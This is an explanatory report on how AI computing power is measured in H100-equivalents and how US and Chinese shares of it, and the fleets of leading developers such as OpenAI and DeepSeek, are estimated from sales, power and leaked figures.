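# US and Chinese shares of AI computing power, and how low-precision training changes the comparison

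## What is AI compute, and how is it measured?

AI compute is the capacity of specialized chips to do the arithmetic that trains and runs artificial intelligence models. Developers in the United States and China compete for these chips because the supply limits how large a model a company can train and how many people it can serve. US firms design most of the chips. Nvidia alone accounted for over 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates how many AI chips exist and who has them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. The US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The main domestic alternative in China is the Ascend line, designed by the Chinese technology company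 Huawei.

Analysts compare US and Chinese AI computing power by converting chips into H100-equivalents, a common unit of arithmetic speed. Simply counting chips is a poor comparison because one AI chip can be fifteen times as fast as another from the same maker. H100-equivalents suit some kinds of AI work much better than others because of how the chips operate.

### Arithmetic and memory

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, usually many billions of them. To process text, a chip multiplies numbers that represent the text by the weights and adds up the results. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, and a chip's speed is the number of these it can do per second (FLOP/s). A teraFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second, and a petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion.

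The chip has two main parts. The processor, or logic die, contains the arithmetic circuits. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor, holds the weights and feeds them to it. HBM is measured by its capacity, in gigabytes, and its bandwidth, the amount of data it can deliver per second. *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, a specification page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists Nvidia's H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, and a peak speed of 1,979 teraFLOP/s for 8-bit numbers.

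Either the processor or the memory can limit a chip's speed, depending on the job. For example, a simple language model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits (one byte) each might run on one H100. It writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip uses every weight in one multiplication and one addition. Those 140 billion operations take about 0.07 milliseconds, but reading the 70 gigabytes of weights from memory takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99 percent of the time. Doubling the memory bandwidth would nearly double the speed, while a faster processor would make almost no difference.

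When a model reads a prompt, by contrast, all the tokens are available at the start, so the chip can fetch each weight once and apply it to the whole prompt. For a 1,000-token prompt, the memory still needs about 21 milliseconds, but the arithmetic now takes about 70, so the processor becomes the bottleneck. Engineers call reading the prompt "prefill" and writing the answer "decode". Together they make up inference, which means running a finished model.

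In training, the developer feeds the model existing text, measures how wrong its predictions are, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. As in prefill, the text already exists, so the chip can work on many thousands of tokens at once, and its arithmetic speed usually limits how fast training runs.

Companies that serve models narrow the gap between arithmetic time and memory-reading time by processing many users' requests together. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* explains that this batching makes better use of the chip. In the example above, reading the weights once could produce a token for each of 100 users, with 21 milliseconds spent on reading and 7 on arithmetic. By this simple calculation, the two times would be equal at roughly 300 users. In practice, the memory also has to hold intermediate results for each conversation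 (the KV cache). The chip rereads this cache for each token, and the cache grows with the length of the conversation, so memory bandwidth usually still limits text generation, even for a provider with many users.

### Fewer bits, faster arithmetic

The example used 8-bit numbers, but developers can choose other lengths. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, eight bits can represent 256 and four bits only 16, so calculations with shorter numbers have larger rounding errors. Common formats include BF16, FP8 and FP4, where the digits give the number of bits.

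In return, the developer gets more speed. According to Epoch AI, halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's throughput. The H100 reaches 989 teraFLOP/s in BF16 and 1,979 in FP8. Shorter numbers also use less memory and take less time to fetch. With 4-bit weights, the 21 milliseconds in the earlier example would fall to about 10.

Lower precision speeds up arithmetic only if the chip has circuits for the format, which engineers call native support. The H100 has none for FP4, so running a 4-bit model on it saves memory and bandwidth, but the multiplications are no faster than in 8 bits. The usual formats in AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Training with so few distinct values needs extra techniques, such as a shared scale factor for each small group of numbers.

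### The H100-equivalent

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, defines the H100-equivalent (H100e) as a chip's peak 8-bit speed divided by that of the H100:

H100e per chip = peak 8-bit speed in teraFLOP/s ÷ 1,979

Multiplying the result by the number of chips gives the compute of a whole fleet. The calculation uses the chip's "dense" speed, not the higher speed that manufacturers advertise for calculations where many of the numbers are zero. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it understands that the major developers now commonly use 8-bit formats for both inference and training.

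The H20, a slower version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, has a peak 8-bit speed of 296 teraFLOP/s. Dividing that by the H100's 1,979 gives about 0.15, so one H20 counts as 0.15 H100s. Huawei's Ascend 950 reaches about 1,000 teraFLOP/s, or 0.5 H100s, and Nvidia's B300 reaches about 4,500, or 2.3 H100s. By this measure, one B300 equals four or five Ascend 950s, or fifteen H20s.

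| Chip | Maker and generation | First shipped | Peak 8-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia, Ampere | 2020 | about 620 | 0.32 |
| H100 | Nvidia, Hopper | late 2022 | 1,979 | 1 |
| H20 | Nvidia, Hopper (for China) | early 2024 | 296 | 0.15 |
| B300 | Nvidia, Blackwell | mid-2025 | about 4,500 | 2.3 |
| Ascend 950 | Huawei | early 2026 | about 1,000 | 0.5 |

Published figures for the same chip can differ slightly. Nvidia sells most of its Blackwell chips inside larger systems, the GB200 and GB300, which Epoch AI notes are rated about 10 percent higher per chip than the standalone B200 and B300. Epoch AI therefore counts each chip in a GB200 as 2.53 H100e. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is due in the second half of 2026.

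Huawei's Ascend 910C, its leading chip of 2025, does not fit the definition because it has no native support for FP8. Epoch AI therefore divides the 910C's 16-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 teraFLOP/s. This comparison is fair for 16-bit work, but it overstates the 910C's relative speed for a developer who wants to train in FP8, because the H100 runs twice as fast in FP8 as in 16-bit and the 910C does not.

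Epoch AI argues that the choice of 8 bits seldom affects comparisons between chips, because halving the bits usually doubles a chip's speed, so the ratio between two chips is the same in every format. Total processing performance, the measure used in US export rules, relies on the same pattern. It is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The B300 is an exception. It reaches 13.5 petaFLOP/s in the 4-bit format FP4, which is three times its 8-bit speed rather than the usual two, and its H100e rating does not reflect the extra speed.

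### What the unit leaves out

H100e measures a chip's rated arithmetic speed, which Epoch AI calls an "imperfect proxy". The H20 shows the problem most clearly. Nvidia designed the chip to stay under US limits on arithmetic speed but gave it unusually high memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that China has bought about 1.5 million H20s, which convert to only about 224,000 H100e. Yet the newsletter considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at inference. The 70-billion-weight model shows why that is plausible. At the H20's 296 teraFLOP/s, the arithmetic for one token takes about half a millisecond, still a small fraction of the time an H100 needs to read the weights. Nvidia mostly removed speed that would have sat idle when generating text for a modest number of users. Training keeps the arithmetic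 circuits busy, so the H20's rating of 0.15 H100e is much more accurate for that use.

The Ascend 950 raises the same problem within a single product. Huawei sells it in two versions that have the same processor, so both count as 0.5 H100e. The 950PR, which Huawei intends for prefill, has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, while the 950DT has 4. On a task limited by memory bandwidth, the 950DT could be two and a half times as fast.

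Networking matters because large models run on many chips at once, and large training runs use tens of thousands. Data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. Nvidia's B300 chip reads its own memory at 8 terabytes per second. Epoch AI reports that each of the 72 chips in a GB300 rack can send 0.9 terabytes per second to the others, but only 0.1 to chips outside the rack. A fleet of weak chips has to split the same job into more pieces, so it exchanges more data over the slow links.

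ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two imaginary countries that each have 2 million H100e. One has about 1.55 million chips and the other has roughly 7 million weaker ones, and the article concludes that only the first could train the next generation of leading models. This argument is based on chip specifications, not measurements, and it probably overstates how firm the limit is. Huawei has tried to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips in one fast network, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei is most competitive with Nvidia in such systems. However, Epoch AI also finds too little evidence from real workloads to assume that these systems make up for the weakness of the individual chips.

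Software can matter as much as any of this. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same GB300 hardware generated 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. Nvidia's software, CUDA, is much more mature than Huawei's equivalent, CANN, so an Ascend fleet is likely to get less done than an Nvidia fleet with the same H100e total.

To measure inference better, Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index for Epoch AI that adds memory and communication between chips to arithmetic speed. It models agentic work, in which an AI system carries out a long task and each request includes a large amount of earlier text. By this index, a chip in a GB300 system has eight times the capacity of an H200, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).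 The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so it counts as one H100e, and the ratio in H100e is only about 2.5. The new index is still calculated from hardware specifications, and when Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. H100e remains the usual unit for national totals and is a reasonable one for training.

### Which chips to count

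Even when two estimates use the same unit, they can differ widely because they count different things. Some count annual production, which is the compute of the chips made or shipped in one year, while others count installed compute, which is the compute of all the chips that exist or are in use at a given date. AI chips are improving and their output is growing so quickly that one year's production can exceed that of all previous years combined. Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and Epoch AI expects it to ship about 23 million in 2026. If both figures hold, nearly two thirds of all the Nvidia compute sold since 2022 will be less than a year old at the end of 2026.

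The ratio of two countries' chip production therefore does not indicate the ratio of their installed compute. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100e in 2026, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. Yet about 10 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, and 72 percent in the United States, according to the summary of import data in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The first comparison covers two companies' output in one year, while the second covers where several years of chips ended up, and a good part of China's came from Nvidia.

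Most estimates use the term "installed" loosely. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready for installation, which may be months before a data center switches them on. It does not subtract retired chips, arguing that they matter little while the total grows this fast. The high end of most of its ranges is about twice the low end, so its uncertainty is larger than the effect of either the delay or the retirements.

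The last distinction is between the company that owns a chip, the developer that uses it and the country where it is located. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading US developers, rent nearly all the chips they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* would assign these chips to the cloud companies, while an estimate of use would assign them to the developers. Use is the hardest of the three to define. For instance, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding such arrangements can change a developer's total by 10 to 25 percent.

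The choice between counting compute by owner, location or user matters more for China, because Chinese developers also rent chips abroad. Suppose a company in Malaysia buys Nvidia chips, keeps them in a local data center and rents them to a developer in Beijing. This compute is Malaysian by owner and location but Chinese by user. ChinaTalk includes such chips in its total for China, while Epoch AI's import data, which are based on location, exclude them.

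## How much of the world's AI compute do US and Chinese companies own?

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which the industry calls hyperscalers, owned about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5 percent. Other published figures for China go as high as 15 percent. Most of the disagreement is about which chips to include, because Chinese developers also use smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad.

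### From revenue to chips

Chipmakers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI usually estimates the number by dividing revenue by an average price. For example, the US chipmaker AMD disclosed that it sold $390 million worth of its MI308X, a chip for the Chinese market, to China in 2025. Epoch AI puts the price at $12,000 per chip, which gives 32,500 chips. Each counts as about 0.66 H100e, for a total of about 21,500 H100e.

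Nvidia's chip sales are harder to estimate because its revenue covers several AI chips at once. Epoch AI divides the revenue among them using executives' remarks to investors, and takes prices from media and analyst reports. Google has mostly kept its own chips, called TPUs, for itself, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* starts with what Google pays Broadcom, which supplies the chips. Epoch AI then estimates the price of a TPU from its production cost and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon's Trainium chips, Epoch AI works mainly from the size of known data centers, and for Huawei's chips it combines outside analysts' estimates.

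Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures, because Nvidia has disclosed some shipment numbers, and least confident in its Amazon figures. The data cover only chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. They leave out China's smaller chipmakers but still include the large majority of the world's AI compute.

### From chips to owners

Some chips are easy to assign to an owner. Epoch AI attributes all TPUs through 2025 to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon and all Huawei chips to Chinese customers. It also assumes that Huawei sold every chip it made, which may not be true.

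Estimating who owns the world's AI compute mostly involves working out who owns Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has said several times that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the customers by averaging estimates from analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia. For 2024, this gives Microsoft about 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue, Meta 11 percent, and Amazon and Google 8 percent each.

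Epoch AI then compares these shares with the companies' capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11 percent in 2025, Nvidia would have received a shrinking part of Meta's capital budget even though AI was driving that budget up. Epoch AI considers this unlikely, so it raises its estimate of Meta's share to about 13 percent.

A share of revenue is also not quite a share of chips, because hyperscalers pay less per chip. Let *h* be their share of the market and *d* their discount. The average price across all buyers is then the full price times (1 − *hd*), while a hyperscaler pays the full price times (1 − *d*). The number of chips a hyperscaler gets, relative to what the average price would suggest, is therefore:

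(1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

Assuming that hyperscalers make up half the market and get a discount of 5 to 10 percent, Epoch AI raises their chip counts by 3 to 6 percent.

For China, Epoch AI counts the chips that Nvidia and AMD designed for the Chinese market, plus the 10 to 20 percent of Nvidia's A100s that Chinese customers probably bought before the export controls of October 2022. This total excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates separately.

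Epoch AI measures the uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with different plausible values for each input. It reports the median result and the range that contains the middle 90 percent of results. Epoch AI notes that the ranges for two owners can overlap even when one almost certainly has more chips, because much of the uncertainty is about Nvidia's total sales and affects both alike.

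The cloud company CoreWeave discloses its power capacity and, for some years, its number of chips, so its figures can be used to partly check the method. At typical rental prices, Epoch AI's estimate of CoreWeave's chip fleet implies revenue of about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion the company reported. This match supports the conversion from power to chips, but it does not test the split among the hyperscalers, which still depends heavily on a few analysts.

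### The results for 2025, and newer data

The world total at the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100e. Google had about 5 million, a quarter of the total, and almost 4 million of that (range 3.1 to 4.5 million) came from TPUs. The other hyperscalers relied mainly on Nvidia. China had just over 5 percent of the total, or a little more than 1 million H100e, which is less than each of the top US hyperscalers owned.

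The 71 percent also understates what US companies own because it leaves out CoreWeave, which had about 850,000 H100e, and Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which had about 550,000. Adding them brings the US share to roughly 78 percent. Much of the rest belongs to smaller cloud companies, some of them American, but Epoch AI has no full breakdown.

These figures are almost a year old, and the stock has grown a great deal since. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs totaling 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI, equal to about half the TPU compute Google had at the end of 2025. Google will not own all of the new chips. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth, and Epoch AI expected it to get 10 to 20 percent of the TPUs made in 2026.

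Epoch AI's import data, summarized in its *Geopolitics of AI*, run into 2026 but show where chips are, not who owns them. Almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, so customs records can show where they go next. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) points out in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that since 2022 China has received about 10 percent of the compute but 18 percent of the chips. The average chip that ends up in China is therefore about half as fast as the world average.

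### Counting China's supply

Epoch AI's ownership figure covers only part of the compute that Chinese developers can use. In an April 2026 ChinaTalk article, Aqib Zakaria tried to count all the compute available to them by adding up legal purchases from foreign companies, smuggled chips, chips made in China and chips that Chinese companies rent through the cloud. The total was about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

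Legal purchases are the best documented of the four because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. ChinaTalk took most of the numbers from Epoch AI.

| Chip | Maker | Main period of sales to China | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| MI250X | AMD | before October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 |
| A800 | Nvidia | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
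| H800 | Nvidia | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | Nvidia | early 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| MI308X | AMD | 2025 | 32,500 | 21,500 |
| Total | | | about 1,970,000 | about 463,000 |

The A800 and H800 were versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made to get around the first export controls. Their arithmetic speed was about the same as the originals', so they have the same H100e values. The H20 makes up three quarters of the chips in the table but less than half of the compute. ChinaTalk's 90 percent range for the total is 395,000 to 570,000 H100e. Most of that uncertainty comes from the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide, so revenue figures do not show how many went to China.

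Chips made in China add about 904,000 H100e. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of these, and nine smaller companies for the rest. The largest of the nine is T-Head, which belongs to the internet company Alibaba and has sold about 70,000 H100e of chips. The conversion to H100e is less certain for Chinese chips than for Nvidia's, because few independent tests have checked whether Chinese chips reach their rated speeds.

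ChinaTalk's median estimates are 452,000 H100e for smuggled chips and 1,026,000 H100e for rented chips. Together they make up more than half of the total, and both come from simulations with many assumed inputs. One court case, in which US prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of a large smuggling scheme, led ChinaTalk to raise its estimate of the chips smuggled in 2025 by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

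### Estimating from demand

ChinaTalk also published a second estimate, by Nick Corvino, which starts from the work that Chinese AI systems do. Corvino and Zakaria did not share their numbers until both had finished. ChinaTalk's demand-side calculation has four steps:

1. Serving all of China's AI users takes about 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Businesses that use AI models through programming interfaces account for about 50,000 of this, the largest single item. The 300 million or so people who only occasionally use a chatbot need about 1,000.
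2. Inference chips are busy about 55 percent of the time, so China needs about 431,000 H100e to do this work.
3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If a training chip runs for four months a year and is busy 80 percent of that time, it supplies 2,336 hours, so training needs about 128,000 H100e.
4. These two pools add up to about 558,000 H100e. Corvino assumes that only 20 percent of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, and divides by 0.2 to get 2.8 million.

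The close match with the supply-side total depends on a rough assumption that 20 percent of the chips were in use, which multiplies the result by five. If 10 percent were in use, the answer would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million.

The calculation also seems to count some idle chips twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20 percent as the share of purchased chips that are working at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes idle chips added in steps 2 and 3. The working chips total about 271,000 H100e, with 237,000 for inference and a yearly average of 34,000 for training. Dividing that total by 0.2 gives about 1.4 million H100e.

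This corrected figure of 1.4 million H100e is still compatible with the supply-side count. The demand-side method estimates how many chips China has bought, so it should be compared with the supply-side total excluding rented chips, which is 1.8 million. The two figures are close given how rough the inputs are. They support an estimate of one or two million H100e for the chips China has, but they provide little evidence about the million it rents.

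### Why the published shares run from 5 to 15 percent

ChinaTalk's components can reproduce most of the published shares. The table below starts with the compute Epoch AI counts as Chinese-owned, adds the other sources one at a time, and divides each running total by Epoch AI's world total of 20 million H100e.

| Chips included | H100e added | Running total | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
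| Legal foreign purchases and Huawei chips | 1,163,000 | 1.16 million | 5.8% |
| Plus chips from smaller Chinese makers | 204,000 | 1.37 million | 6.8% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 452,000 | 1.82 million | 9.1% |
| Plus rented chips | 1,026,000 | 2.85 million | 14.2% |

The figure in the first row is close to Epoch AI's "just over 5 percent", so the two organizations nearly agree on the chips they both count. This figure suits estimates of what Chinese companies own through official sales, but it is a poor guide to whether export controls work because it leaves out chips obtained by getting around them.

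The third row, about 9 percent, is the best estimate of the compute that Chinese companies actually have. Smuggled chips are the main uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median of 660,000 H100e, which would raise the share to about 10 percent. China's share in the import data is roughly the same, but this is partly coincidence because those data cover a longer period.

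The last row is the right one for comparing what developers in the two countries can use. ChinaTalk describes its total as about an eighth of the world's compute, although 2.8 million out of 20 million is 14 percent, which is closer to a seventh. The estimate's 90 percent range corresponds to 9 to 24 percent of the world's compute. The rented chips in this row belong to other companies, including US ones such as Oracle, which rents chips to TikTok's owner ByteDance. Adding the 14 percent to the hyperscalers' 71 percent would therefore count some chips twice.

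ChinaTalk published a new model in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* in November 2026. In it, rented chips make up about a fifth of China's supply, down from over a third in the April estimate. The article appears to put the rented clusters at roughly 1.2 million H100e, which would mean China's total supply has grown to around 6 million H100e. China's share of the world total may not have risen, because the world total has also grown.

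The older 15 percent figure comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which reported that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in its dataset and China had 15 percent. The dataset lists individual clusters, large groups of connected chips, that researchers found through public information. Epoch AI maintains it as GPU Clusters, and it covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute, according to the technology site Tech Jack Solutions.

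Because coverage is so limited, each country's share depends heavily on which clusters the researchers found. Analysts at the Federal Reserve (2026) warn that the Chinese numbers are lower bounds, because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. But most US compute is missing from the list too, so the true Chinese share could be higher or lower than 15 percent. The 15 percent figure is close to ChinaTalk's 14 percent only by coincidence, since it is a share of known clusters, while ChinaTalk's figure depends on a million rented H100e. Estimates based on chip sales have replaced the older figure for national totals.

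### Official Chinese totals

The Chinese government publishes its totals in exaFLOP/s (EFLOPS, or a thousand petaFLOP/s). *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites official data that put China's AI compute at 788 EFLOPS in 16-bit precision by June 2025. The market research firm IDC projected 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of that year. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a government speech that gave 1,590 EFLOPS for the same date.

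One EFLOPS equals about 1,000 H100s at the H100's 16-bit speed. The June figure therefore converts to about 800,000 H100e, IDC's projection to 1.05 million, and the figure from the speech to 1.6 million. All three are roughly comparable to ChinaTalk's estimate for the chips in China, which is 1.4 million H100e without smuggled chips and 1.8 million with them.

The official figures cannot give China's share of the world's AI compute because there is no world total compiled by the same rules. The reader's comment also does not include the precision behind the 1,590 EFLOPS. If the speech meant 8-bit operations, the total would be only 800,000 H100e. Chinese statistics also define compute in different ways. A Chinese index translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, put the country's "infrastructure compute" at 140 EFLOPS in 2021, a category that includes ordinary data centers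 as well as AI ones.

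## How much compute do the leading AI developers on each side use?

OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for all the chips that Chinese companies held themselves. Epoch AI has not published similar estimates for Chinese developers. The most specific figure comes from a leak, which put DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company known for its low-cost models, at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia chips in July 2026.

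### The five largest US developers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the five US developers with the most compute. It counts all the chips, owned or rented, that a developer uses for research, training and inference.

| Developer | H100e, December 2025 (median) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
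| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and DeepMind's estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Power capacity in an OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and the lab's estimated share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Two well-documented data centers |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI.

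### From gigawatts to H100e

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its capacity over time. It gave the figures in electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the last figure to H100e in four steps, shown here with the middle value for each input:

1. Epoch AI assumes that the 1.9 gigawatts most likely means the peak draw of the computing equipment alone. After small adjustments for rounding and other errors, it uses 1.95 gigawatts.
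2. An H100 or H200 draws 1,275 watts, including its share of the server, and a GB200 draws 1,833. Other computing equipment in the data center adds about 14 percent, which brings the totals to 1,453 and 2,090 watts.
3. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions match what Nvidia was selling about three months earlier. By the end of 2025 this gives 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell chip.
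4. Those 2.48 chips together draw about 4,240 watts. They supply 1.48 H100e from the Hoppers and 2.53 from the Blackwell, or 4.01 in total.

Dividing the power by 4,240 watts and multiplying by 4.01 gives the fleet:

1,950,000,000 ÷ 4,240 × 4.01 ≈ 1.84 million H100e

Epoch AI's full model gives 1.74 million, partly because it also includes older A100s, which supply less compute per watt.

The estimate depends heavily on the chip mix. With 1.95 gigawatts, OpenAI could run about 1.3 million H100e if the chips were all Hoppers, or 2.4 million if they were all GB200s. Newer chips are also why OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while its power only tripled. If the 1.9 gigawatts included cooling and other building loads, OpenAI would have had just over 1 million H100e. Epoch AI finds that surprisingly low and gives this reading a 10 percent chance.

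Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its cloud spending, which was reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It divided OpenAI's estimated rate of spending at the end of 2025 by the price of renting compute, which gave 1.64 million H100e, with a range of 1.14 to 2.41 million. If spending grew at a steady rate, it had reached about $25 billion a year by December, or about $1.70 per H100e-hour. SemiAnalysis found prices of $1.30 to $1.60 for three-year contracts that August, so the estimate is plausible. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method 384,000.

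### The other four estimates

The main evidence for Anthropic's compute is a memo from a competitor, OpenAI, which told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute that year, only 42 percent of what OpenAI spent. Anthropic may have spent less because it added most of its capacity late in the year, or because it paid less per chip, since about half its fleet probably consisted of Amazon's cheaper Trainium2 chips. One Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, already had about 470,000 H100e, so a total above 1 million H100e is credible.

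Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are parts of larger companies, so Epoch AI has to estimate how much of the parent's compute each one gets. It assumes that 69 percent of Google's 5 million H100e was in operation and that DeepMind used 46 percent of that, which gives DeepMind 1.58 million H100e. The 46 percent figure is largely guesswork, and Epoch AI considers anything from a third to two thirds plausible. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, and roughly half of its operating chips ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its social networks.

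SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because SpaceX, its parent company, has disclosed how many chips its two large data centers near Memphis contain.

### Most AI compute goes elsewhere

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) compares such figures with the number of chips in operation, which is lower than the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 because chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100e were running, and the five developers used 38 percent of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, and that OpenAI probably used 10 to 15 percent.

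The rest goes to recommendation systems, smaller developers, companies that run freely available models, and AI for images, video, biology and robotics. A national total is therefore a poor guide to how much compute any one laboratory uses. Google owned more AI compute than any other company, but its own laboratory may have had less to use than OpenAI, which owned almost none.

The leading developers' share of the world's compute is probably rising. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Some outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Epoch AI thinks this points to another fourfold increase in their compute, which would bring OpenAI to about 7 million H100e. It expects the world total to grow about threefold.

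Anthropic reportedly planned to spend about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. In May it agreed to rent SpaceX's entire Colossus 1 data center, which has about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. SpaceXAI still had about 1.1 million H100e in mid-2026 because SpaceX was expanding quickly.

### DeepSeek's leaked figures

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only US developers so far. Epoch AI says this is because it knows the US industry better. Information about Chinese developers comes from a few company disclosures, leaks and outside estimates, most of which do not include a chip count.

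DeepSeek is the exception because minutes of a meeting between its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors leaked in July 2026. According to Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, the minutes put the company's computing resources at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek paused a funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. This suggests the meeting took place but does not confirm the numbers.

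"H-series" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the H100 or the much slower H20. If Liang meant the H100, DeepSeek had about 20,000 H100e, or about 1 percent of what OpenAI had used half a year earlier. If he meant the H20, DeepSeek had about 3,000 H100e.

According to the minutes, Liang also reportedly said that Huawei had allocated about 16,000 accelerators to DeepSeek, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia B-series (Blackwell) chips. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* identifies the Huawei chips as Ascend 950s and says that "bigger internet companies" received more. The allocation is not DeepSeek's total, because it came from a single supplier and DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips. At 0.5 H100e each, the 16,000 chips come to about 8,000 H100e. If they had all arrived and were included in the 20,000 H100e, they would make up two fifths of DeepSeek's fleet.

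Four thousand Blackwell chips would be 9,000 to 10,000 H100e, so by 8-bit speed Liang's comparison is 15 to 25 percent too favorable to Huawei. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, tested the four-to-one ratio on several measures:

| Measure | Ascend 950s per Blackwell chip | Blackwell equivalent of 16,000 Ascend 950s |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 | about 8,000 |
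| Inference throughput | 2.9–3.3 | 4,800–5,500 |
| Liang's statement | 4 | 4,000 |
| Peak arithmetic speed | 4.5–5.1 | 3,100–3,600 |
| Training throughput | 8–10 | 1,600–2,000 |

The four-to-one ratio is therefore reasonable for inference but far too generous for training, where arithmetic speed and networking matter more and one failed machine can delay thousands of others. The two throughput rows come from Cunningham's engineering model, not from tests of the chips. The memory and inference rows also assume the 950DT, the version with faster memory, which was not due until late 2026. If DeepSeek's allocation consisted of the 950PR, a Blackwell chip would have about five times the memory bandwidth, and four-to-one would look generous for generating text too.

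Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips could handle DeepSeek's current customer traffic, which gives some support to the leaked figure. DeepSeek later confirmed, in December 2026, that Ascend chips were carrying large-scale user traffic, but it gave no total, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*.

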